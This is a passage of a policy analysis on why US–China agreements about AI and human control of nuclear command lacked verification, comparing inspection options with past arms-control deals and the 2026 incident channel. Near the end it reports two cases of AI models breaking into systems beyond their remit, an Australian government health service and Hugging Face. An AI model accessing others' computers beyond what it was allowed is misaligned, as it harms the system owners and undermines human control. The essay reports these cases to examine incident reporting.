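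Next, the two governments could exchange descriptions of their doctrine and launch procedure. Each would explain who may order a launch, who confirms the order, what software may do at each step and what happens if the leader is dead or cannot be reached. The United States has already published part of this, including that the president alone can authorise nuclear use, on the advice of senior military leaders. China would have to disclose much more than it ever has.

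A government's written description of how it controls nuclear use proves little by itself, but it gives the other side specific claims to compare with later evidence. If China stated that a general must confirm every warning before it reaches the leadership, a defector's account could contradict that. The most dangerous part to disclose is the plan for when the leader is dead or missing, because an enemy hoping to win by killing the leadership first would want to know it. That plan is also where an automated launch system would most likely appear. A government could fake the whole document, and very few people in the country would know enough to notice.

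Observed exercises would come closer to showing how officers actually behave. Visitors from the other country would watch officers receive a simulated warning, check it, pass it up the chain of command and respond. The visitors could ask the host to include a false alarm at a time they chose and see whether anyone caught it. Such an exercise would show that the people at that site knew how to question the machine's output and could stop the process.

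A demonstration for visitors would also show how long each step takes, which communications links the force depends on and what sort of false alarm its officers find convincing. An enemy could use this information to plan an attack or deceive the warning system. The host could cheat by bringing in its best crew and running the software in a mode that waits for approval, then changing the setting after the visitors left.

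Perry World House's argument about organisations is somewhat reassuring here, because officers are unlikely to rely in wartime on a procedure they have never practised. Exercises are therefore fairly good evidence of how people use a warning or advisory system. They are much weaker evidence about a launch system, which would operate without the officers.

### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann proposed verifying, after the fact, that a human had ordered a particular attack, which would not require anyone to read the weapon's software. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a program contains no autonomous option, and thought governments would find the attempt far too intrusive. An inspector would have to search all the code for a few hidden lines, and could not be sure that the weapon was running the same code they had inspected.

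Their design for drones and other remotely operated weapons works as follows.

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control console saves a record. It includes what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device called a "glass box", whose hardware and software are open for anyone to examine, computes a short digital fingerprint of the record and stamps it with the time. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different fingerprint.
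3. The console sends the stamped fingerprint to the weapon. A second glass box there stores it and notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation visit from time to time, check the boxes and collect the fingerprints. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If a dispute arises over one attack, the organisation asks the state for that record and checks it against the fingerprint.

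The console's fingerprint must be timestamped before the firing, or the command could not have caused the shot. The fingerprints are meaningless strings of characters, so inspectors learn nothing from them. A state that had kept to the rules could prove it by opening one record and leaving the rest sealed.

Nuclear weapons would need a different version because, unlike drones, which fire often, nuclear missiles have never been fired in war. In peacetime the records would have to come from exercises and routine tests of the command links. They could show that someone with the right key had authorised each simulated order. If a single missile were ever launched by accident, the record might also help establish whether a person had sent it. But a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and an inquiry would take days at least.

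The fingerprints would reveal little, but their number and timing would show how often a force exercises and when it goes on alert. A state could hide this pattern by adding dummy records. It would be harder to persuade a general to attach a foreign-approved device to a nuclear launch console, even if the device's designs were published. The general would reasonably fear that it could block a genuine order.

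A state could fake the evidence in several ways. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person. An officer could let a machine use his key, and today's AI can generate a convincing video of hands on a console, which would have been hard to make in 2013. A state might also build a second launch path that bypasses the recorded console. The box on the missile would detect that a launch had no matching fingerprint, but only after the missile was in the air.

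Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures would be enough for weapons aimed at people and at nonstrategic military targets, but they did not claim to have solved the nuclear problem and thought strategic weapons might need something stronger.

### Inspection under managed access

The strongest measure would be to send inspectors into launch centres under managed access, which would let the host cover anything irrelevant to the inspection. Inspectors could not usefully search the software, so they would do better to check the hardware. The two countries could, for instance, agree to leave a physical gap in each launch circuit that only a hand-operated switch could close. Inspectors could examine the switch, trace the wires on either side and seal the panel, while screens hid the rest of the room. New START applied the same principle when its inspectors counted warheads under covers.

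An inspection like this would prove that, on the day of the visit, the site could not launch a missile unless someone moved the switch. It would also reveal the site's location and layout, and probably something about its communications. China would have particular reason to object, because foreign inspectors would need to know where at least some of its mobile missile launchers were. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua study that found growing Chinese and Russian concern about American technology for tracking such launchers.

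A country could cheat by running a hidden wire around the switch or keeping an undeclared launch centre elsewhere. But the simplest way to cheat is to move the automation further up the chain of command. Software in the capital could decide on war and send an authenticated order, and crews would move their switches in good faith. Inspectors could verify that people launched the missiles, but to verify that a person made the decision, they would have to inspect the leader's own command post, which neither country is likely to allow.

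### An illustrative inspection

Suppose, for illustration, that the two governments had accepted 18 inspections a year, the number allowed under New START. One country has a single launch centre, and during the year it changes the software so that a launch order no longer needs human approval. Inspectors arrive at random times without warning. If the change lasts *d* days and an inspector who visits during that time recognises it with probability *r*, the chance that inspectors detect it on at least one of the 18 visits is 1 − (1 − *rd*/365)¹⁸.

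| How long the change lasts | Chance of catching it if inspectors always recognise it | Chance if they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 day | 5% | 2% |
| 7 days | 29% | 16% |
| 30 days | 79% | 53% |

Inspectors might well catch a 30-day breach, at least if they knew what to look for, but they would almost certainly miss one that lasted a day. To have a 90% chance of catching a one-day breach, they would need to make about 840 visits a year, or more than two a day.

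New START could rely on 18 visits because violations were slow to undo. A crew that had loaded two extra warheads onto a missile could not easily remove them between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. But an operator can reverse a software change within hours. If the host gets a day's notice and needs six hours to restore the human approval step, it can hide a breach that has lasted all year before the inspectors arrive.

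The example also makes inspection look easier than it would be in other ways. A real nuclear force has many sites. A government also has little reason to run a launch system in quiet times, when the risk of an accident outweighs any benefit. It would turn the system on in a crisis, perhaps for a few days, when it would be most likely to find an excuse to keep foreign inspectors out.

A hardware rule would make a breach somewhat easier to detect. Rewiring a launch circuit takes longer than changing a setting, and a broken seal stays broken until the next visit, so inspectors would not have to arrive during the breach itself. But they could inspect only the sites they knew about, and they could not tell from a seal on a switch who had sent the order.

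### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks published suggestions for the two governments: Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Their proposals, described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), include a hotline, a shared definition of meaningful human control, and red lines around nuclear command. Neither government had publicly endorsed them when the article appeared.

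Jiang proposed the hotline as a dedicated military line for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, an official could explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, suggests a smaller first step. The relevant agencies on each side would name emergency contact points for AI.

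Of the three ideas, the hotline would be the easiest to check, since either side could place a test call. But a duty officer who picks up a test call may not answer during a crisis. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who recalls that in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. Even if someone did answer, they could not prove that an AI operation had been an accident.

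Jiang wants a shared definition so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Anyone could check whether the governments had published one, but checking whether their forces followed it would be as hard as checking human control itself.

One of Jiang's red lines would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. This restates the Lima principle more clearly by naming AI, but a breach would be just as undetectable. Jiang would also bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson similarly proposed that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.

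The red lines on cyberattacks would be easier to check than the Lima statement in one respect, because some of the evidence would be in the victim's own computers. American engineers could examine an intrusion into an American network without asking China for access. They might find out what the intruder had done and, with luck, where the intrusion had come from. But they could not tell from this whether a Chinese officer had ordered the attack or a program had exceeded its instructions. Sisson cites this difficulty as a reason to keep humans in charge of such attacks, but it would also prevent anyone from verifying that humans were in charge.

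A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command, whether a person or a machine began them, would be easier to check. The victim would still have to trace the intrusion to its source and show that it was more than spying, but would not have to prove how the other government decided to attack. But both militaries would have to give up attacks that Sisson's rule would let a human order.

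## Why none of the statements included verification

Neither government has reported proposing a way to verify what it promised at Woodside, in Geneva or in Lima. With no reported refusal to help explain the lack of verification, any explanation has to rely on what the two governments said and did elsewhere.

Several explanations are plausible, and each points to an obstacle to verification. One way to test whether an obstacle was important is to ask if the two governments would probably have agreed on some checks without it, or would have issued the same statement anyway.

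### A principle to build on

The simplest explanation is that neither government was trying to write a verifiable agreement. They wanted a principle that both could state in public, and they left the rest for later. Sullivan said roughly this in Lima and has since argued it at more length. He notes that nuclear verification protocols took years to devise and decades of diplomacy to maintain, and he thinks AI is at the start of a similar process. Cold War history supports his view, since Washington and Moscow did not accept extensive inspections on their own soil until fifteen years after their 1972 agreements.

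There is little sign that either country wanted more than a statement. Before the Woodside summit, Breaking Defense reported that there was no indication either would accept a binding limit on its freedom of action in AI, and noted that US law arguably stops a president from accepting one without Congress. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the publication that the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement.

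This explanation fits all three statements, but it amounts to saying that the governments left out checks because they didn't want any. It doesn't explain why they wanted so little. Governments that mean to build on a principle also tend to arrange the next step. None of the three statements set a date for one, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he was not projecting any further steps.

### Secrecy and the weaker nuclear power

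To verify the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, each country would have to show a rival how its launch orders travel and what happens if its leader dies. Neither would do that willingly, and the United States had as much reason as China to keep foreign officers out of its command posts.

Besides their concern for secrecy, Chinese officials consider equal transparency unfair between countries with unequal forces. They made this argument at a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2025, after the American delegation said the United States had twice disclosed the size of its arsenal. "China doesn't have over 5,000 nuclear weapons to display," the Chinese delegation replied, according to the *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The delegation argued that identical obligations would reinforce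 the advantages of some countries and undermine the security of others.

China's secrecy about its nuclear arsenal makes military sense. A country with thousands of warheads can safely publish the number, because plenty would survive any attack. A country with a few hundred depends more on hiding how many it has and where they are. RSIS cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024, compared with 3,708 American ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* adds that China used to regard most measures for reducing nuclear risk as counterproductive. Because China had already promised never to use nuclear weapons first, it thought such measures would mainly make its retaliatory force less secure.

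China offers openness about its intentions instead. The State Council Information Office wrote in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that transparency "in intentions and policies" has the most practical significance. It described China's no-first-use promise as the most practical transparency measure. By this standard, the Lima sentence lacks nothing, because it publicly states an intention.

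China also wrote in a 2025 submission to the United Nations that nuclear disarmament verification "must be coupled to specific nuclear disarmament treaties" and that nobody should design a universal template. A sentence that two presidents affirm at a summit is not a disarmament treaty, so under this rule the question of verifying it does not arise.

China accepts some arms inspections. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, and the State Council's office writes that no other country has received more. But that convention applies the same rules to all its members, and China does not depend on chemical weapons to deter an attack. China's nuclear policy has also changed, and Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, counted transparency among the most obvious recent changes.

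The argument from weakness has also lost some force as China has built more weapons. The estimates that RSIS cited rose from 350 warheads in 2021 to 500 in January 2024, though the gap with the United States is still large, at more than seven to one. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper gave only a limited glimpse of the reasons for the buildup.

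A more serious problem is that China's argument is mostly about the number and location of weapons, while the Lima promise is about who decides to use them. The argument explains why China would refuse to let inspectors near its mobile missile launchers, but not why the two governments left "human control" undefined. They could have agreed on a definition without revealing where any missiles were.

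Secrecy and weakness do not explain the lack of verification at Woodside or Geneva, where the two sides made no nuclear promise. They may be part of the reason China did not make such a promise in 2023, but agreeing to a timetable for talks would not have exposed anything.

### Export controls

China was the weaker side in AI, and its main grievance was the American export controls on chips, which the United States would not negotiate over. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, written after the Geneva talks, describes how China resisted American efforts to discuss the risks of AI separately from the controls. Many Chinese experts on AI governance thought the American approach was disingenuous, or a gambit to lock China into second place. They saw the risks as distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

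Each side understood the other fairly well. Sullivan told The Times that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". But he told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

US export controls on chips would have been an even bigger obstacle to verification than to talks. Almost any check on AI training would start with a list of large data centres and the chips inside them. The US Commerce Department could also have used that list to learn which restricted chips had reached China and who was using them. Even a Chinese official who took the dangers of AI seriously would have had good reason to refuse to provide it.

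This explanation fits the Geneva talks best. Like McGuire, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames their failure on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. The disagreement probably did not take up the whole meeting. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, and that both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war.

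The Geneva talks would not have produced any verification measures even if China had never mentioned chips, because the United States had ruled out deliverables and a joint statement in advance. It did so partly because of the dispute over chips, as it did not want to seem to be bargaining over technology.

The export controls mattered less at Lima. China endorsed human control over nuclear weapons while the export controls were still in force, so the two governments could set that dispute aside for a statement that required neither of them to give anything up. It is unclear whether they could have done the same for an inspection.

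### Methods, institutions and time

Sullivan gives a technical explanation for the difficulty. He writes that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but that counting algorithms and working out what each can do is "quite another" thing. Lawfare likewise concluded after the Woodside summit that low trust and hard verification problems might delay any shared view on nuclear command for some time.

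The lack of a tested method is a strong explanation for the lack of inspections at Lima, since nobody had a proven way to confirm from outside that a human would make the decision to use nuclear weapons. It can't explain Woodside, where there was no obligation to check, or Geneva, where anyone could have monitored a promise to meet again.

Methods for verifying AI agreements are missing partly because governments have not asked for them. Inspectors could count warheads under New START because officials had spent decades working out how. China's rule that nobody should develop verification measures apart from a specific treaty makes the problem worse, because negotiators hesitate to sign a treaty they can't verify, and researchers would have to wait for the treaty before designing the checks.

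One explanation, from Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The US Commerce Department's testing centre can evaluate a model but can't control its release, and China has no evaluator with clear authority. Asia Society thinks the Geneva channel lapsed after Biden left office mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it.

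This conflicts with the Carnegie Endowment's account, in which the Americans did send technical experts. "Technical" may have a different meaning in each account. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, but neither ran an agency that tests models. The lack of institutions is a good explanation for why nobody kept the dialogue going, but a weaker one for what the presidents said, because they did not need a testing laboratory to set a date.

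Finally, the Biden administration was running out of time, with fourteen months left at Woodside, eight at Geneva and nine weeks at Lima. RSIS warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. If Chinese officials thought so too, they had little reason to make major concessions to an administration that might soon leave office. By the Lima meeting Trump had won the election, and nobody could have negotiated inspections of nuclear command in nine weeks. But fourteen months was plenty of time for a timetable and a few meetings, so lack of time does not excuse the omissions at Woodside.

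### The 1998 promise not to target each other

The United States and China had made an unverifiable nuclear promise before. On 27 June 1998, President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that their countries would stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Jiang said this showed that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. Clinton claimed that the move would completely eliminate the prospect of an accidental launch, as Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*.

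Nobody outside either missile force could check the promise. A missile's target is data in a computer. The Federation of American Scientists explains that some detargeted American missiles held no target information, while older Minuteman III missiles, whose computers needed a constant setting, were aimed at the open ocean. Crews could restore the real targets within seconds or minutes, so an inspection could show only where a missile was aimed at that moment.

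The detargeting promise changed nothing on the American side. A Pentagon briefing ten days later, recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*, indicated that the two sides had worked out no details and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The United States made a similar promise at Lima, where it agreed to something it was already doing.

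China had earlier refused to agree on targeting unless the United States also promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Under its doctrine, the United States had always rejected such promises as "essentially meaningless and unverifiable", according to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). The targeting promise Clinton accepted was just as unverifiable, but it required no change in American war plans. Nobody can say whether either country kept it, and China still lists it in the 2025 white paper as part of its arms control record.

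Two of the explanations for 2023 and 2024 look weaker after this comparison. Clinton had two and a half years left in office, so a statement can lack verification even when a president isn't about to leave. At the same summit, the two governments also agreed on a new arrangement for end-use verification, which checked that Chinese buyers of advanced American technology were using it as they had said they would. They could therefore agree on checks even in a sensitive area. China presumably accepted them because it wanted the technology, and in 2024 the United States was offering no technology in return.

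### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not use hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or "knowingly support" others who did. This promise was much easier to monitor than the later AI statements, because hackers leave traces in their victims' computers, which American investigators could examine without China's permission.

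Private companies did much of the monitoring. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that the American security firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, the number fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. US Assistant Attorney General John Carlin confirmed the finding. According to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), private security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

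But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 and the later threat of sanctions. It saw the agreement as only one point in a longer change. A later internal FireEye study, described in a Lawfare article, gave the agreement somewhat more credit. After September 2015, FireEye saw far less Chinese hacking to spy on Western companies doing genetic research in medicine and agriculture. The article acknowledges that FireEye might have missed some attacks or the hackers might have become stealthier.

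Both sides could also argue over the wording. The agreement banned theft for commercial gain but not ordinary spying, so the same break-in could be a violation or not, depending on what the thief did with the files. After the agreement, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some of the intruders collected files on navigation technology, which is useful to both an air force and a manufacturer. The word "knowingly" was also hard to apply, because FireEye often could not tell how far the Chinese government was directing a group.

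In June 2016 a senior American official would not say that China was fully complying, but told Reuters that FireEye's report would inform the government's monitoring, according to NDTV. The two governments had just held a second round of talks on the agreement, to which China sent senior officials. China's foreign ministry said it opposed commercial cyber-espionage "in all forms" (Carrier Management, 2016). FireEye's figures stop nine months after the agreement, so they do not show how long the restraint lasted.

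In 2015, Obama and Xi produced a partly defined obligation, some observable evidence and a series of meetings without a treaty or an inspector. Xi was also the Chinese leader at Woodside and Lima, so it is hard to argue that a summit promise between the two countries has to be vague. But the United States had more leverage in 2015, because it was threatening sanctions over a specific activity it wanted China to stop.

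### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the American and Soviet governments signed in May 1972, is the oldest and most successful of the three comparisons. In the late 1960s the two countries' warships had bumped into each other, and their aircraft had made threatening passes. The Federation of American Scientists lists the agreement's rules, which a ship's captain could follow. Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks on the other side's vessels, shine lights at their bridges or drop dangerous objects near them. The agreement also gave each navy a way to complain, through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and required an annual meeting to review how it was working.

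Crews checked compliance with the U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement themselves. A mock attack on a ship has witnesses on both sides, so neither navy had to reveal anything secret to prove what had happened. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that naval staffs negotiated the whole agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. Starting the talks took longer, since the United States proposed them in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted only in 1970.

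The procedure faced a hard test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) writes that the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow.

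M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected to postponing the review. He argued that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow and raised the incidents, but declined the more extravagant social events.

John Lehman, secretary of the navy under Reagan, said in 1983 that the Americans would raise patterns of Soviet harassment at the next annual meeting, "and those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. Two years later, Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This was a participant's impression, not a count, but he belonged to an administration that had little trust in Soviet promises. The agreement has not prevented every incident. In 2016, according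 to the U.S. Naval Institute, two Russian attack aircraft made low passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, but the crew could see them.

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea succeeded partly through luck, because ships meet in the open, where each side can see what the other does. Nuclear command is hidden, so even if the Lima agreement had been modelled on the 1972 one, neither side could have observed whether the other was complying. That obstacle did not apply at Woodside and Geneva, where the two governments could easily have copied the 1972 agreement's named contacts and annual meeting for a dialogue on AI.

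### Confidence-building or arms control

The 1972 agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons on either side, so arms control specialists class it as a confidence-building measure. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) thinks American and Chinese diplomacy on AI should also be judged as confidence-building. She was writing about the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026, but her argument applies to the earlier statements too. She does not count such steps as arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they come without enforcement or verification. She thinks it is more useful to ask whether they reduce secrecy and help the two rivals communicate, so that neither starts a conflict by accident.

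This is a fair objection to comparing Lima only with New START. In support, Perry World House argues that the treaty methods of the superpower era are unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes, and that cooperation on AI has already made modest progress against nuclear risks by other means. China has described the danger in similar terms. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation".

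But confidence-building measures are supposed to help each side understand the other, and undefined words do little for that and can even cause new misunderstandings. The day after Lima, both governments could have claimed full compliance without checking with their militaries. Each could also have believed that the other had promised more than it had. If American intelligence later learned that Chinese software was drafting strike orders for a leader to approve, Washington might think Beijing had broken a promise that Beijing believed it was keeping.

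Lonergan could reply that a vague promise is better than none, and that governments often clarify their words later. The US and Soviet navies did this within a year, when the first meeting under their agreement led to a ban on simulated attacks against nonmilitary ships. This was possible because they had already scheduled the meeting. Lonergan is right that the three AI statements could be worthwhile without inspectors, but they needed either clearer wording or another meeting, and confidence-building measures have had both since 1972.

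### Which explanation fits which statement

The lack of verification is easiest to explain in the Woodside statement. The presidents promised only to talk, so a date and an agenda would have been enough to check whether they kept the promise. Neither secrecy nor technology prevented them from setting these. They most likely didn't because the two sides had not agreed on the purpose of the talks. The Americans wanted to discuss dangers, while the Chinese wanted to discuss cooperation and the restrictions on their industry, and any written agenda would have forced them to choose.

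For the Geneva talks, the evidence, including both governments' own accounts, favours export controls as the explanation. The controls were the Chinese delegation's main complaint and gave the Americans a reason to rule out results before the meeting began. Weak institutions on both sides help explain why nobody revived the talks.

At Lima, nuclear secrecy, China's position on transparency and the lack of a tested method would each probably have been enough to rule out inspections, and the nine weeks left in Biden's term were too few to overcome any of them. These obstacles don't explain why the presidents did not define human control. A definition would have reopened a sentence that had already taken more than a year to negotiate, and it would have obliged both militaries to say which uses of AI they meant to keep. Both governments probably preferred to keep the sentence without a definition,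 though this is a guess about their motives and relies mostly on American testimony.

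## The Trump–Xi agreements of 2026 and whether they added checks

The Trump administration inherited the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear decisions and did little with it for more than a year. In 2025, the closest either country came to reaffirming it was General Cotton's Senate testimony and a broad statement on human control in China's November white paper.

Both governments could easily have repeated the principle in late 2025, when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of putting AI into nuclear command. The United States voted against it, and China apparently abstained. Neither vote cancelled the Lima sentence. Nuclear powers often decline to support resolutions about their weapons that other countries have drafted, whatever they think of the principle. But there was little evidence that the Lima sentence was growing into a norm. In mid-2026 Asia Society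 still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

### Beijing and New York

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Biden and Xi had made the same promise at Woodside two and a half years earlier.

China seems to have had more reason to want the talks this time. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society traces part of the change to Mythos, an AI model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released to a limited group. Chinese officials first treated it as hype, or as a pretext for restricting China's access. They then worried that American firms would build such tools and keep them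 from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. If she is right, Chinese officials had come to see a practical threat in dangers they had reportedly considered academic in Geneva.

In July Reuters reported that the first talks would take place in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Expectations were low, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told the paper that the two sides might agree on basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model", though definitions had already been on the agenda in Geneva.

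Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) writes that the United States proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents relevant to national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, although China's foreign ministry had described the earlier Geneva talks in almost the same words.

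Bessent and He far outranked the officials who went to Geneva, and could commit their governments to more. They also ran the trade negotiations. Neither was in charge of an agency that tests AI models or a military that might use them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists issues the new dialogue still had to settle, including who would take part and how the dialogue would relate to the export controls on chips.

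### Trump's resistance to curbs

Trump lowered expectations in the week of the summit. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, before he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice.

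Xi seemed to take a different position when he stood beside Trump a few hours later and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Roytburg notes that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before, and that the wording let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi's remark committed China to nothing in particular, so he gave up no more by making it than Trump did by refusing.

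Trump's public posture was fairly consistent with Bessent's diplomacy, because a hotline does not slow any laboratory down. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue and said in the same post that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That position is compatible with a hotline but probably rules out inspectors.

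Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed to the Security Council that governments start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China instead started with a two-country alert system, without a ban or a way to verify one.

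### Two texts, two names

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list the next day as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI together.

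| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

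These texts on AI are more alike than any the two governments have issued after earlier summits. After Woodside, the Americans wrote about risks and the Chinese about cooperation, but this time both wrote about risks and benefits. Officials had clearly worked from a common draft.

The two governments' accounts differ most visibly over what they agreed to call the subject. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "artificial", whereas researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a future AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt Trump's term. China then published a list that didn't use it.

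The difference in wording matters when someone has to apply the text. Suppose a Chinese company's ordinary customer service program malfunctions and floods American hospitals with calls. Under the Chinese wording, this is an AI incident. Under the American wording, it is an SI incident if "SI" means what Trump means by it, but clearly not one if "SI" has its usual technical meaning. A government that didn't want to report an incident could pick the reading it preferred.

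The dates also differ slightly. The White House said "by November" and China said "in November", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the White House's wording. Still, both governments had named a month, which they had not done at Woodside, in Geneva or after Sullivan's talks in Beijing.

Xi's main requests that week included looser American controls on chips, according to Roytburg, but China's list of outcomes includes no such concession. The two countries still promised to set up a hotline, although the dispute over chips had dominated the Geneva talks. A hotline doesn't require anyone to disclose where their chips are, so the agreement gives little reason to think China would accept the inventories that checks on training would need.

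Xinhua also reported, below the eight official outcomes, that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The item contains no date and no reference to AI. The memorandum may still matter more for nuclear risk than the AI channel does, because it involves the people who control the weapons.

### The incident channel as a form of monitoring

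Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel in a speech on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he said either government would be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

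A channel of this sort is a weak form of monitoring because each government learns only what the other chooses to share about the laboratories in its country. New START also relied on self-reporting, but inspectors could check the reports. The AI channel has no inspectors, so a long silence could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that a government has chosen not to report a problem.

The governments would first have to decide what to report. Neither has published a definition of an incident, and that definition could determine whether cases like the following two from 2026 are reported. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. That summer, OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

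In both cases, an American model broke into someone else's computers, but neither victim was Chinese. The United States could reasonably say that it did not have to call China about either, especially under the narrower wording of Bessent's New York proposal, which covered incidents related to national security. China could reply that a model able to break into an Australian ministry's systems could also break into a Chinese ministry's, and that it wanted to hear about such incidents.

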